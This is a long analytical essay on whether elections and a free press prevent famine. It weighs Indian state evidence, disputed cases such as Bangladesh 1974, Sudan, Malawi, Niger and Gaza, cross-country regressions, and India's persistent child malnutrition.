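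The councillors had good reason to care about the report cards. New quotas for women unexpectedly barred about a third of them from standing again in their own wards, and their parties had to decide whether to nominate them in other wards. Parties favoured those whose report cards showed more spending on the poor, and voters also rewarded the parties for good records. Results have been mixed in other experiments, where researchers gave voters flyers or showed them videos shortly before an election. The Delhi councillors, by contrast, had two years' notice and could change what they did before voters judged them.

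### What elections add

Besley and Burgess also tested whether governments responded more to shocks where elections were more competitive. They measured competition by the gap in seats between the Congress party and its main rival.

| Condition | More ration-shop grain after a bad harvest? | More relief spending after floods? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher newspaper circulation | Yes | Yes |
| Higher turnout at the previous election | Unclear | Yes |
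| Closer competition between parties | Yes | Weak evidence |
| Election in the same or next year | No sign | No sign |

Ration shops distributed about 15 percent more grain in election years and the years just before them, but the increase did not depend on the harvest. Governments seem to have given out more grain before elections without becoming more responsive to hunger. Party competition also does little to explain why Maharashtra handled its drought better than Bihar, since by this measure Maharashtra had the least competitive politics of the sixteen states over the period.

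The model depends on voters rewarding relief. *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?* (Cole, Healy and Werker, 2012) tested whether they do, using 21,532 Indian constituency contests from 1977 to 1999. It used monsoon rain because rain matters greatly to farmers and politicians cannot control it. For each standard deviation rainfall was from the best level for crops, harvest value fell by 5.4 percent and the ruling coalition lost 3.25 percentage points of the vote.

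State governments typically raised relief spending by about 19 percent in response to weather that bad. The extra spending won back roughly half a percentage point of the vote, or a seventh of what they would otherwise have lost because of the weather. Voters reward relief, but even a government that responds well usually does worse than it would have with good rains. The half-point is a rough estimate because relief figures exist only for whole states. Competent governments may also both provide more relief and win votes for other reasons.

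Voters who punish a government for the weather may be acting rationally, because a farmer knows that his income has fallen but may not know how much of the loss a better government would have prevented. Indian voters also blamed the party in charge of the state. After bad rains, sitting legislators from the ruling coalition lost about 2 percentage points of the vote, while those from the opposition gained about 2.

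Voters' short memories are harder to defend. Only rain and relief in the year before an election affected the result, although states normally vote every five years. This evidence suggests that a government that handles a drought badly in its second year will not lose votes for it at the next election. Governments appeared to react more to bad weather in election years, but the difference could be due to chance. If elections were the only pressure, famine prevention would depend heavily on how soon the next election was. But newspapers, protesters and opposition parties can embarrass a government in any year.

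Voters in more literate districts were no more likely to reward relief and no less likely to punish bad weather. This fits poorly with Besley and Burgess's model, in which governments gain votes from relief because informed voters notice it. But literacy is only a rough guide to who follows the news, since people who cannot read can still hear it from others.

### Which kinds of help win votes?

Very severe disasters seem to get more attention than their damage alone would justify. *Do Voters Appreciate Responsive Governments?* (Cole, Healy and Werker, 2008), an earlier draft of the final article, compared the worst tenth of weather with the next-worst tenth. Crop losses were 12 percent in the worst weather and 8 percent in the next-worst, but relief spending rose by 57 percent and 16 percent respectively. Voters were also about twice as responsive to relief spending in the worst weather.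 The final article left this analysis out, so it is only suggestive, but it fits Sen's view that democracies deal better with conspicuous disasters than with quiet ones.

Voters also seem to favour help that goes to them personally. Bardhan, Mitra and colleagues, in *How do voters respond to welfare vis-à-vis public good programs?*, surveyed rural households in West Bengal. People said they had benefited from both welfare payments and local public goods, which are open to everyone, but only the welfare benefits won their votes. Relief wages and rations also go to particular people, which may make them more attractive to politicians than a drainage scheme that prevents floods.

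Politicians can also gain from choosing where to declare a drought. Tarquinio (2019) compared rainfall with drought declarations in three southern Indian states between 2008 and 2018, assuming that a declaration makes voters favour their local legislator. Officials were supposed to follow a rainfall formula, but did so only "to a degree".

Preventing a disaster may win fewer votes than relieving one. Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021) quotes a study of American elections by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, who found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. If Indian voters behave the same way, a government that builds up grain reserves in a good year will get less credit than one that sends food after people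 have begun to starve.

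## Have famines happened in democracies?

Sen claims that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine, which one clear case would refute. This is a much stronger claim than the finding that Indian state governments gave somewhat more relief where more people read newspapers. Bihar's death records are too poor to establish whether it was such a case. Critics have also pointed to famines under elected governments in Bangladesh, southern Sudan, Malawi and Niger. More recently, people starved in Gaza during a war fought by Israel, which holds regular elections.

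### Bangladesh, 1974

Floods and soaring rice prices brought famine to Bangladesh in 1974, less than three years after independence and a year after an election. Hossain (2025), in *Theorising the politics of famine*, puts the deaths at around 1.5 million, or 2 percent of the population. The prime minister, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, acknowledged about 27,000.

The government knew what was happening. People were dying on the streets of Dhaka, the capital, by August, and in September Mujib told the United Nations that the floods had created "almost a famine situation". Hossain thinks he also understood how much a famine could damage him. Yet nearly 60 percent of the government's food rations went to townspeople, who made up less than 9 percent of the population, so the average town dweller got roughly fifteen times as much as the average villager. Some relief kitchens gave out bread worth only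 200 or 300 calories a day.

Hossain argues that the government fed the towns first because the starving rural poor were no threat to it, while factory workers, civil servants and the urban middle classes were already angry about prices. The United States agreed to send food aid only a year after the first request. The delay left less food to share out, but it doesn't explain why the towns came first. Mujib's government responded to political pressure from the towns, and this made relief for the villages worse. Villagers had most of the votes, but the next election was years away.

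Bangladesh is a weaker counterexample to Sen because opposing the government was dangerous. Left-wing parties campaigned over food, and a group of intellectuals accused the government of causing the famine. But by late 1974 the government's paramilitary force had jailed or killed many on the far left and driven others underground, while the government's opponents had killed thousands of ruling-party workers. In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), the famine scholar Alex de Waal compared famines with each country's score for freedom of expression in V-Dem, a dataset that rates political systems. He counts the famines in Bangladesh, China and North Korea among the large ones that fit Sen's argument.

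Mujib set up a one-party state in early 1975, after the famine, so his doing so cannot show that Bangladesh was undemocratic when people starved. Army officers murdered him in August, and military governments held power for most of the next fifteen years. Bangladesh has had no famine since. Hossain argues that its rulers had learned mass hunger could destroy a government, a lesson that did not depend on elections.

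### Southern Sudan, 1986–89

Sudan had an elected government under Sadiq al-Mahdi from 1986 until a coup in 1989, and throughout that time it was at war with southern rebels, the Sudan People's Liberation Army. *The Political Economy of Famine in Sudan and the Horn of Africa* (2021) puts the deaths in 1988–89 at over 300,000, mostly southerners. O'Brien, in *Sudan's Killing Fields*, thinks as many as half a million may have starved, although in 1988 Sudan had its best harvest in at least a decade.

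De Waal investigated the famine at the time and blamed both sides, in a report quoted in the World Peace Foundation's *Starvation as a Weapon of War in Southern Sudan, Thirty Years On*. The SPLA besieged towns, shot down aircraft and attacked relief convoys. The government used militias and let army commanders steal or obstruct food aid, while blaming the delays on transport and paperwork. According to EBSCO's *Sudanese Civil War Uses Hunger as a Weapon*, donors predicted that thousands would die without prompt action, but the government made no effort to get relief to the south.

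Sudan had relative freedom of expression in these years, but its newspapers seem to have put little pressure on the government. Burr and Collins write in *International Response* that relief flights made headlines in Khartoum, the capital, in late 1988, but that there was little in-depth reporting. Foreign coverage may have mattered more, since it seems to have helped persuade al-Mahdi to accept a Red Cross relief programme. The worst year of the famine was already over by March 1989, when, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989), he sent his interior minister to seek a truce so that food could reach 100,000 people reported to be starving.

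Sudan is the hardest of the cases for Sen. The famine was large, the government had won an election, and journalists had some freedom to criticise it. The government had lost control of much of the south, but that is a poor excuse, because it obstructed food that it could have let through. Elections did not change its behaviour, perhaps because the victims belonged to a minority with little political weight. Development GAP's *Sudan no simple solutions* notes that an earlier, northern-oriented government had steadily eroded the self-rule that a 1972 settlement gave the south.

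### Malawi, 2002

Malawi was at peace during its 2002 famine, and nobody was trying to starve its people. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, found that the country had competitive elections, a fairly free press and a government that paid close attention to food. President Bakili Muluzi had won a second term in 1999 by 52 percent to 45, in a vote international observers considered substantially free and fair. Malawi had a lively private press, and Rubin found no sign that the government censored reports of hunger. Muluzi's supporters did attack journalists, but the attacks were over his attempt to stay for a third term. The state also controlled the main radio stations, and in a 2000 survey 43 percent of people said they never got news from newspapers.

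Floods in early 2001 cut the harvest of maize, the staple food, by about 30 percent, and maize prices then more than quadrupled. Estimates of the death toll differ enormously. Devereux first suggested 1,000 to 3,000, then 300 to 500 in an article with Howe. Later, he and Zoltan Tiba scaled up local surveys to get 46,000 to 85,000 "hunger-related" deaths. That range counts deaths that people linked to hunger rather than excess deaths, and the two are hard to separate in a country where at least 15 percent of adults had HIV. Rubin puts excess deaths in the thousands.

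Malawi's government did much of what Sen would expect. In August 2001 the agriculture minister warned foreign donors of a food crisis and asked for help. A former deputy minister worried in public that the government would lose votes in 2004 if it handled the crisis badly. But aid paid for more than 40 percent of the budget, and donors were withdrawing it. The IMF withheld $47 million because of overspending. The European Union suspended $13 million and demanded another $7 million back after an audit found irregularities. Donors also underestimated the crisis. As late as January 2002, FEWS NET expected the country to have more than enough food overall, because it relied on inflated figures for cassava.

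Rubin concludes that Malawi's failing relations with donors mattered more than its political system. The best evidence is that there was no famine in 1992, under the dictator Hastings Banda, even though the maize harvest fell by about 60 percent and the grain reserve was low. Malawi received 234,000 tonnes of cereal food aid that year, compared with 48,000 in 2002, and also imported far more maize.

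However, donors had reasons for their distrust. They had advised the government to reduce its grain reserve to about 60,000 tonnes, but by the summer of 2001 the reserve was empty. Politically connected people allegedly sold about 168,000 tonnes of it at a large profit, three and a half times the food aid Malawi received in 2002. Brookings' *Democratic Governance Is Critical to Averting Famines in Africa* blames the famine on officials who held back this grain until ordinary people could not afford it. Muluzi replaced the responsible minister and an anti-corruption bureau investigated, but only after the grain was gone. The comparison with 1992 supports Rubin's view that outside food decided the outcome, though corruption at home made Malawi need that food and made it harder to get.

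### Niger, 2005

In Niger, the elected government did not want to admit that there was a crisis. President Mamadou Tandja had won re-election at the end of 2004 in a vote that observers called free and fair. In May 2005 a UN agency described the country as a "model democratic state". That August, Tandja told the BBC that "the people of Niger look well-fed".

Drought and locusts had damaged Niger's 2004 harvest, but not severely. *Millet Prices, Public Policy and Child Malnutrition* (2013) reports that the harvest fell 9 percent in a year but stayed above the five-year average. Rubin (2009), in *The Niger Famine*, cites a figure 11 percent below that average. Cereal imports also fell, millet prices doubled and livestock prices dropped. Households that lived by selling animals had about a quarter of their 2004 buying power. The government sold grain at subsidised prices, but it had too little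 to sell and the poorest could not afford it. In July the UN had to ask the government to start giving food away.

Local journalists who reported on the hunger risked punishment and were called unpatriotic. When the government put a 19 percent tax on basic foods, protests broke out. The authorities jailed five of the organisers and warned reporters not to cover them, but then dropped the tax on most of the goods. Protest could therefore change policy in Niger, but the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) led the demand for famine relief, rather than the opposition or the national press. Large amounts of foreign aid began to arrive only in June and July, helped by BBC footage.

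Rubin used an MSF survey and an estimate of the normal death rate to calculate about 48,000 extra deaths among 2.4 million people short of food. A World Vision survey, which did not cover the worst months, gave about 13,000. Both figures come from applying death rates in hard-hit areas to a much larger population, and Rubin claims only that the toll was in the thousands.

Gary Eilerts, who managed FEWS NET for the American government, denied that this was a famine. In the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Niger 2005*, he pointed out that almost all the severely malnourished patients were infants, and that many children in the same districts were malnourished even in good years. He called Niger's permanent condition "something much worse" than famine. Rubin suspects that agencies avoided the word because they had failed to predict the crisis. Even so, Eilerts's evidence makes the number of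 extra deaths less certain, though it does not excuse the government for letting them happen.

### Gaza, 2025

Israel has contested elections and newspapers that criticise the government, but Palestinians in Gaza cannot vote in its elections. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Israel fought a war in Gaza and restricted the supplies that could enter. From early March to mid-May 2025 it let in no food. In August the IPC's review committee found a famine in the area around Gaza City, with more than half a million people in Phase 5.

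Israel's government denied that there was a famine. It said the analysts had used partial data and a lower threshold for malnutrition and had ignored the aid it was letting in, and it blamed Hamas for stealing food. The threshold was lower because the analysts had measured the circumference of children's arms, for which the IPC uses a cut-off of 15 percent rather than the 30 percent it uses for weight and height. Israel's objection to the data was stronger, since the committee had no reliable count of deaths. But good data were scarce because of the war and restrictions on access.

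Gaza's famine classification ended in December 2025, though conditions remain fragile. Whatever courts decide about individual responsibility, the case shows that a government can be accountable to its own voters while people who cannot vote in its elections starve under its restrictions.

### Can Sen's defenders explain these cases?

| Famine | Freedom to criticise | Estimated deaths | Could the victims vote? |
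|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 1974 | Limited | 27,000 (official) to 1.5 million | Yes |
| Southern Sudan, 1986–89 | Relatively high | 300,000 to 500,000 in 1988–89 | Unclear |
| Malawi, 2002 | Fairly high | 300 to 85,000 | Yes |
| Niger, 2005 | Under pressure | Thousands, perhaps 48,000 | Yes |
| Gaza, 2025 | High inside Israel | Unknown | No |

Defenders of Sen's claim can argue that too few people died in Malawi and Niger for these cases to count as famines. This is fair if they fix the cut-off in advance, and Sen did write of "substantial" famines in 1999. But de Waal's cut-off of 100,000 deaths favours small countries. Niger, with 13 million people, would have reached it only if one person in 130 had died, while India today would reach it if one in 14,000 died. A death rate is a fairer measure, and surveys in badly hit districts found about 1.9 deaths per 10,000 people a day in Malawi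 and 1.5 in Niger. Both are below the modern IPC famine threshold of two, though Malawi's only narrowly. The defenders' argument is therefore sound, but in making it they concede that democracies can let thousands of people die.

The reply that these were not functioning democracies is harder to defend. Brookings argues that most African countries are still consolidating their democracies and lack strong courts, parliaments and newspapers. That may be true, but observers had praised the elections in both Malawi and Niger before the famines. Downgrading the two countries because they then had famines would be circular, though one reader of Daniel's blog post argued that no country with a famine can count as a functioning democracy. Political killings in Bangladesh and threats against reporters in Niger are better evidence that a democracy was not functioning. By that standard, Bangladesh fails,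 Niger is doubtful and Malawi mostly passes.

De Waal also suggests that some governments had no capacity to act. This is plausible for Malawi, which asked for help early and had little money of its own. It does not explain Niger's case, because the government there asked for only enough grain to cover about 15 percent of the shortage and then played the crisis down. Rubin calls this explanation ad hoc. It also weakens Sen's argument, because he held that even poor governments could afford to prevent famine. If they need foreign money to do so, their voters cannot punish the donors who decide whether to provide it.

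The remaining defence of Sen's claim is that the victims were outside the political community. This follows from his reasoning, since a government has less to fear from people who cannot vote against it. But the defence needs a strict test, such as whether the victims could vote in the last election, because if it covers anyone whom politicians neglect, it can explain away every famine. De Waal notes that scholars have used it for Niger, where it fits badly because the feeding centres filled up in districts of the Hausa, the country's largest ethnic group. It fits Bangladesh even worse, because most voters there lived in the countryside. The strict test does exclude Gaza, but applying it there means admitting that democracy may offer no protection to people who cannot vote for the elected government that rules or besieges them. Whether the test excludes southern Sudan depends on how many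 of the victims had been able to vote.

Sen's claim is defensible in a narrower form: large famines among a government's own voters are very rare where people are free to criticise it. De Waal's data support this. Of the famines he plotted where freedom of expression scored at least half of the maximum, only southern Sudan's killed 100,000 people or more. He also found few famines in countries with above-average freedom for their region, and almost all of those were in states too weak to act or struck groups that someone was targeting. But each qualification excludes a case that would otherwise count against Sen, so these five famines cannot also test the narrower claim. Bangladesh and southern Sudan are the closest to counterexamples. The dead in Bangladesh were mostly citizens with votes, so the claim holds there only if people were not really free to criticise Mujib's government. In southern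 Sudan it holds only if most of the victims had no vote.

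## What do comparisons across many countries show?

The disputed cases show that an elected government can let people starve, but not how often this happens or whether dictatorships do worse. To find out, researchers have compared many countries over several decades, which is difficult because famines are rare. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) covers 130 countries outside the rich world from 1972 to 2000. Of its 2,399 country-years (one country in one year), only 35 had any recorded famine deaths, and in 23 of those fewer than 1,000 people died. Five famines killed 100,000 or more.

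The death counts are also unreliable. Most come from EM-DAT, a disaster database that compiles figures from UN agencies, aid organisations, insurers and the press. A government that keeps reporters out can prevent deaths from being recorded there. The study omits North Korea's famine of the 1990s, which killed at least 600,000 people, because other figures for the country were unavailable.

Most democracies are richer and more peaceful than other countries, and a regression can control for these differences. But Plümper and Neumayer's regression has eleven explanatory variables and only twelve famines that killed more than 1,000 people.

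### When doing nothing costs fewer votes

Sen thought a democratic government could not ignore a famine and stay in power. Plümper and Neumayer reply that it sometimes can, because people who are not hungry have to pay for the relief. If the government buys grain at home, food prices rise in the rest of the country. If it lets in cheap imports, farmers lose income, and if it pays for public works, taxes or debts go up. A government that wants to stay in power compares the support it would lose by acting with the support it would lose by doing nothing.

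Suppose a government would lose the votes of 7 percent of the electorate if it did nothing about a famine (4 percent who are hungry and 3 percent who are angry on their behalf), but 9 percent if it raised taxes to pay for relief. It loses fewer votes by letting people starve. If foreign donors supply the grain, the government might lose only 2 percent over the tax rise, and it will act. A bigger famine can also change the decision because more voters are hungry or angry, though relief then costs more.

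Dictators make the same calculation about the small elite they depend on. Members of this elite rarely starve, but they may own farms or shops that lose money in a famine. A dictator can compensate them directly and leave everyone else without help. An elected government usually has too many supporters among the victims to compensate them individually, so it is more likely to choose relief that reaches everyone affected. In their article of the same title, Plümper and Neumayer (2009) base this argument on selectorate theory, which holds that rulers provide more public goods when they need the support of more people.

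In North Korea, officials and soldiers took much of the foreign food aid, while whole regions that mattered little to the regime received none. India's government let foreign aid workers help distribute grain in Bihar in 1967. It relied on American supplies rather than taking more grain from other Indian states, whose voters would have noticed the loss.

The theory predicts that democracies will have some famine deaths, but fewer than dictatorships, and that their advantage will grow as a famine affects more people and more food aid arrives. It depends on relief being so expensive that it loses the government votes, so it is most plausible in poor states, where famines are most likely. It explains why a government might ignore hunger in a rebel region, since its own supporters may not object. Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge that it does not explain why a government would deliberately create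 a famine.

### What the 35 famines show

The regression results fit the theory. The table gives the main model's coefficients as changes in predicted deaths, with the other factors held constant.

| Change | Fall in predicted famine deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One point more on a seven-point scale of political rights | 54% | 24–72% |
| One step down a four-step scale of civil conflict | 79% | 42–92% |
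| $100 more income per person a year | 46% | 35–54% |

Moving from the bottom of the political rights scale to the top reduces predicted deaths by a factor of about 100. Moving from the most severe civil conflict to none reduces them by about as much, as does an extra $750 in annual income per person. These are large extrapolations from few famines, but they give no reason to rank democracy above peace or income.

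The political rights scores come from the American organisation Freedom House. When Plümper and Neumayer used the Polity index, another common measure of democracy, the effect was weaker. In a simpler version of the model, it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Food aid seems to reduce deaths much more in democracies. If 16 percent of the population is affected, the coefficients imply that 100,000 tonnes of aid cuts predicted deaths by about 95 percent in a democracy and by just under half in an autocracy. If only 2 percent are affected, the same aid cuts predicted deaths by about a quarter in a democracy and hardly at all in an autocracy.

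This only partly tests the theory. The regression lets the effect of the affected group's size differ in democracies only in combination with food aid, so it cannot show whether elected governments respond better to large famines when they have to find the food themselves. Donors may also send aid sooner to governments they trust, which would make aid look more effective in those countries.

The nine famines in democracies killed an average of 43,000 people, and the 26 in autocracies an average of 82,000, but two famines account for most of these deaths. Sudan's in 1988 caused nearly two-thirds of the deaths in democracies, and Bangladesh's in 1974 caused about 70 percent of those in autocracies. Without these two, the averages are about 17,000 and 25,000. If Bangladesh counted as a democracy because it had held an election the year before, the democratic average would rise to about 190,000,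 far above the autocratic one. Neumayer has released the data, so other researchers can check how much the regression depends on such decisions.

Democracies had deadly famines only a little less often than other countries. They made up slightly less than a third of the countries and had nine of the 35 famines, or about a quarter. If the type of government had made no difference, they would have had about eleven. These figures do not adjust for income or war, but they suggest that any advantage democracies have is more in limiting the number of deaths than in preventing deadly famines altogether.

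Plümper and Neumayer tested whether inaccurate death counts could explain their results. They ran the model 1,000 times, each time changing about 15 percent of the death tolls at random by up to half. The estimated effect of political rights stayed well below zero. Real errors can be much larger, since the highest estimate for Bangladesh is more than fifty times the lowest.

The model also holds constant the share of people who needed emergency help. A government that acts early keeps that share down, so the regression does not measure the benefit of keeping people out of danger.

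### Counting famines instead of deaths

Francesco Burchi ran a similar analysis in 2011 on 102 low- and middle-income countries from 1972 to 2006. Sutter (2011), in *State legitimacy and famines in Sub-Saharan Africa*, describes it as confirming Sen's argument. Burchi found fewer famine deaths where political rights were stronger. He also found fewer where the World Bank rated governments as less corrupt and more effective. This second finding held among both democracies and autocracies, which supports the view that competent administration saves lives under any kind of regime. But the ratings began only in 1996, which left fewer than 500 observations. They also rely partly on perceptions, so a government may get a low rating because it has just mishandled a famine.

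Sutter reports that Rubin, who studied the famines in Malawi and Niger, tried different models and measures and found no robust evidence that the type of government affects whether a famine occurs. This may be compatible with Burchi's result, because Burchi counted deaths and Rubin counted famines. Democracies could have famines almost as often as other countries but lose fewer people in each, which is roughly the pattern in the 35 famines.

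Sutter also preferred to count famines, arguing that a yes or no is more reliable than an estimate of deaths. The study recorded 126 famines in 36 African countries between 1980 and 2005, 32 of them in democracies. These numbers are weak evidence against Sen's argument because both labels are too loose. The democracies include South Africa in 1988, when most of its people could not vote in national elections, and Somalia in 1992, when it had no working central government. The famines include Botswana's droughts of 1982 and 1992, although Sen uses Botswana as an example of successful prevention. A yes-or-no measure does not depend on unreliable death counts, but it treats a food shortage with few deaths the same as a famine that kills a quarter of a million people.

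Sutter's own explanation is state legitimacy, meaning how far citizens accept the state's right to rule. Famines were less common in countries with more legitimate states, even after allowing for rainfall, civil war and the type of government. The measure of legitimacy combines ethnic division with how closely the state grew out of the society it governs. Legitimacy could matter because local people cooperate with officials they accept, or because governments neglect groups they do not regard as their own. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations.

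### Famine and freedom of expression

For the World Peace Foundation, De Waal plotted famines against freedom of expression rather than elections. Most famines in the data, especially the big ones, happened where people were not free to speak. In India, freedom of expression rose sharply after independence and famines became smaller, though they had already become rare under the colonial Famine Codes.

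These plots have no controls, so they cannot separate the effect of censorship from the effects of poverty or war. They also include only places that had famines or came under review for one, so they don't show how many countries with heavy censorship avoided famine. De Waal's comparison with regional averages partly makes up for this, because if freedom made no difference, famines should be fairly common on both sides of the average.

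De Waal also maps the countries where officials restrict the collection of humanitarian data, and nearly all the recent crises he examines occurred in those countries. The exception is Madagascar, where the crisis was caused by a long drought, there was no war, and far fewer people died. This pattern is consistent with the idea that secrecy makes famines worse, but it is equally consistent with the idea that war causes both the secrecy and the worse famines.

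### What happens when food aid is cut

Gamso (2024), in *Food Aid Shocks and Food Insecurity*, argues that elected leaders have a reason to replace lost food aid quickly, because voters can remove them if they fail. Gamso identified sharp falls in the aid that countries received and used UN food insecurity data to check whether hunger then rose. It rose in autocracies, while democracies coped better, according to Gamso's own account of the research in Food Manufacturing's *Hunger Rises as Food Aid Falls*.

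Plümper and Neumayer's estimates suggest that losing aid could do more harm in democracies. If a democracy saves more lives with each tonne of aid, more people should die there when the aid stops. Their model predicts many famine deaths even in democracies if a large share of the population is affected and no food aid arrives. Gamso, however, studied food insecurity in general, while Plümper and Neumayer studied deaths in famines. An elected government may be able to replace lost aid in an ordinary year but not after a disastrous harvest, as Malawi's could not in 2002.

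Donors also cut aid for reasons that can themselves increase hunger, such as a coup or fighting that makes deliveries dangerous. This is less of a problem for the cuts since 2025, because many began with decisions in donor countries. In July 2025, the United States closed its Agency for International Development, which had been the world's largest provider of food aid. The places with the worst hunger now are mostly at war, and few of their governments could lose power in a free election. If Gamso is right, these governments are the least likely to replace the missing food.

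### Earthquakes and floods

Other disasters provide more cases to compare than famines alone. The economist Matthew Kahn found in 2005 that democracies lost fewer people to natural disasters, other things being equal, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

Earthquakes are a harder test of elected governments than famines, because a government has to act years before anyone is in danger. Most deaths come from collapsing buildings, so strict building rules can prevent them. Plümper and Neumayer (2011), in *Earthquake Mortality and Damage*, explain that governments often neglect such rules because safe construction costs money now, nobody can say when the earthquake will come, and voters who would not pay for stronger houses themselves may resent a government that forces them to.

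Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper (2011), in *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention*, found that earthquakes of similar strength and location kill fewer people in countries where strong earthquakes are common. Frequent danger makes preparation politically worthwhile. The effect is stronger in richer countries and weaker in corrupt ones, where builders can bribe inspectors to ignore building rules.

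Elections alone do not seem enough. The working-paper version of *Earthquake propensity and the politics of mortality prevention*, which covers 1960 to 2005, reports that young democracies respond less to earthquake risk than old ones. Autocracies with well-organised ruling parties also do better than other autocracies. A party that expects to rule for decades may care about a disaster 20 years away, while a politician in a new democracy may care only about the next election. Famine prevention is easier in this respect, because the victims and the relief usually appear within one term of office.

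Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025) studied the largest sample, more than 2,000 floods between 2000 and 2018, in *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*. They combined satellite data on each flood with estimates of how many people were exposed, and tested their model on floods they had not used to fit it. Democracy, good institutions and peace all helped predict fewer deaths, even after allowing for economic development.

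*Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* (2025), a summary of the research, estimates that flood deaths would fall by nearly half if every country matched New Zealand in democracy, institutions and peace. The severity of armed conflict was a robust predictor of deaths. In Libya, for example, years of civil war had left dams in poor repair before a storm killed more than 10,000 people in 2023. But the estimate assumes that all three factors change together, so it does not show how many lives elections alone would save. The fact that a factor predicts deaths also does not prove that it causes them. An earlier analysis of 2,194 large floods between 1985 and 2008 found that year-to-year changes in income and institutions had no direct effect on deaths once a flood had begun.

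*Government repression and the death toll from natural disasters* reports that deaths are highest in moderately repressive countries and lower at both extremes. It suggests that the most repressive governments prepare better because they expect no foreign help. Those governments may also be the best at hiding deaths, which would produce the same pattern.

### Elections, free expression, income or peace?

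Peace is the factor most consistently linked to fewer deaths. Civil conflict is associated with more deaths in both famines and floods, and many of the exceptions on de Waal's chart were in countries at war. Income also has a strong effect on famine deaths in Plümper and Neumayer's model, and higher income makes governments more likely to prepare for earthquakes.

Political freedom probably reduces deaths as well, but the evidence is weaker. The estimated effect depends on which democracy index researchers use, and it shows up more in the number of deaths than in the number of famines. It also seems to depend on whether the government can get food.

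These comparisons cannot separate the effect of elections from that of free expression, because countries with one usually have the other. The best evidence comes from India, where all the states held elections but state governments responded more to bad harvests in states where more people read newspapers. This is some reason to think the press adds protection beyond what elections provide.

The effects of democracy are also hard to separate from those of peace. If elections make civil war less likely, a regression that holds war constant leaves out the lives that elections save by preventing war. But wars also destroy democracies, so if the regression does not account for war, a country that loses its elections and its food supply to the same war will look like evidence that elections prevent famine.

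## Why has India prevented famine but not chronic hunger?

India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's since it became independent in 1947. Later droughts have killed people, but far fewer. Yet a larger share of young children are dangerously thin in India than in almost any other country. If newspapers and elections push Indian governments to prevent famine, we need to explain why the same pressure has done so much less to reduce chronic undernutrition.

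### How much hunger remains

The latest National Family Health Survey covered about 679,000 households in 2023–24. It found that 29.3 percent of children under five were stunted (too short for their age) and 19.0 percent were wasted (too thin for their height), according to *NFHS-6 (2023–24)* (2026), a summary from the Consulate General of India in São Paulo. The world averages for 2024 were 23.2 percent for stunting and 6.6 percent for wasting, according to UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026). A year earlier, UN agencies had put India's wasting rate at 18.7 percent, the highest of any country, according to Down To Earth's *India has highest rate of wasting in the world*.

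| Children under five | 2005–06 | 2015–16 | 2019–21 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stunted | 48.0% | 38.4% | 35.5% | 29.3% |
| Underweight for their age | 42.5% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 31.8% |
| Wasted | 19.8% | 21.0% | 19.3% | 19.0% |

Stunting has fallen by more than a third since 2005–06, but wasting has hardly changed. After the survey of 1998–99, India Together complained that the share of underweight children was falling by only one percentage point a year, and that India would need another forty years to reach China's level. Since 2005–06, the underweight share has fallen by an average of 0.6 points a year.

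Adults' diets have improved more clearly, at least in quantity. India's undernourished population has fallen by 42 percent in 20 years, according to UN figures in NDTV's *India's Undernourished Population Falls 42%, But Cost Of Food Big Challenge* (2026), though about 520 million people still cannot regularly afford a healthy diet.

The Global Hunger Index, which a group of European organisations publishes, combines undernourishment with stunting, wasting and deaths among children under five. Outlook India's *India Ranks 100th In Global Hunger Index* (2026) reported in October that India came 100th of 122 countries, with 9.8 percent of its people undernourished. The Ministry of Women and Child Development's reply to parliament, *India's Rank in Global Hunger Index* (2026), called the index "deeply flawed" because three of its four components describe children's health rather than hunger in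 the whole population. The India Forum (2022) had made the same objection, adding that disease and poor health care also affect those three components. It also said that the undernourishment figure came from a survey of only 3,000 households. That seems to confuse two FAO measures, since FAO estimates undernourishment mainly from a country's food supply and how unevenly people eat.

The government is right that the index does not measure hunger alone, and a country's rank is a poor guide to how its people live. But the objection does not affect the figures for stunting and wasting, which come from the government's own survey.

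A second official source gives a much lower figure for wasting. Staff at nearly 1.4 million childcare centres record children's measurements in an app called the Poshan Tracker. In June 2026 it showed 29.0 percent of children stunted, almost the same as the survey, but only 3.0 percent wasted, less than a sixth of the survey's figure. The two sources cover different children at different dates, but that does not easily explain why they differ so much on wasting when they nearly agree on stunting. The staff who enter the data also run the feeding programme, so they may have a reason to report good results.

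### More deaths than China's famine

In 1989, Dreze and Sen compared India's ordinary deaths with China's famine of 1958–61, which false grain reports had helped to prolong. India's death rate in 1986 was 12 per 1,000 people, and China's was 7. They applied the difference to India's population of 781 million:

(12 − 7) per 1,000 × 781 million ≈ 3.9 million extra deaths a year

The highest estimate of famine deaths they cited was 29.5 million, and

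29.5 million ÷ 3.9 million ≈ 7.6 years

India's death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years or so than the largest famine on record caused.

The death toll of China's famine and India's yearly extra deaths are both uncertain. Ó Gráda (2007), in *The Ripple that Drowns?*, lists estimates of the famine's toll from 15 million to more than 30 million, and thinks 25 million as plausible as 15 million. China also failed to record some ordinary deaths. The demographer Judith Banister corrected for this and put China's death rate at 8.0 per 1,000 in 1984, which would narrow the gap with India to 4 per 1,000 and reduce India's extra deaths to 3.1 million a year. The table gives the years India would take to lose as many people as China's famine killed.

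| Deaths in China's famine | Gap of 5 per 1,000 | Gap of 4 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 3.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 23 million | 5.9 years | 7.4 years |
| 29.5 million | 7.6 years | 9.4 years |

All the answers are under ten years. The economist Utsa Patnaik complains in *Republic Hunger* that Sen helped turn the figure of 30 million into "popular folklore". If she is right and fewer people died, China's famine is a less extreme example of what can happen without a free press, but India's ordinary deaths pass its death toll even sooner.

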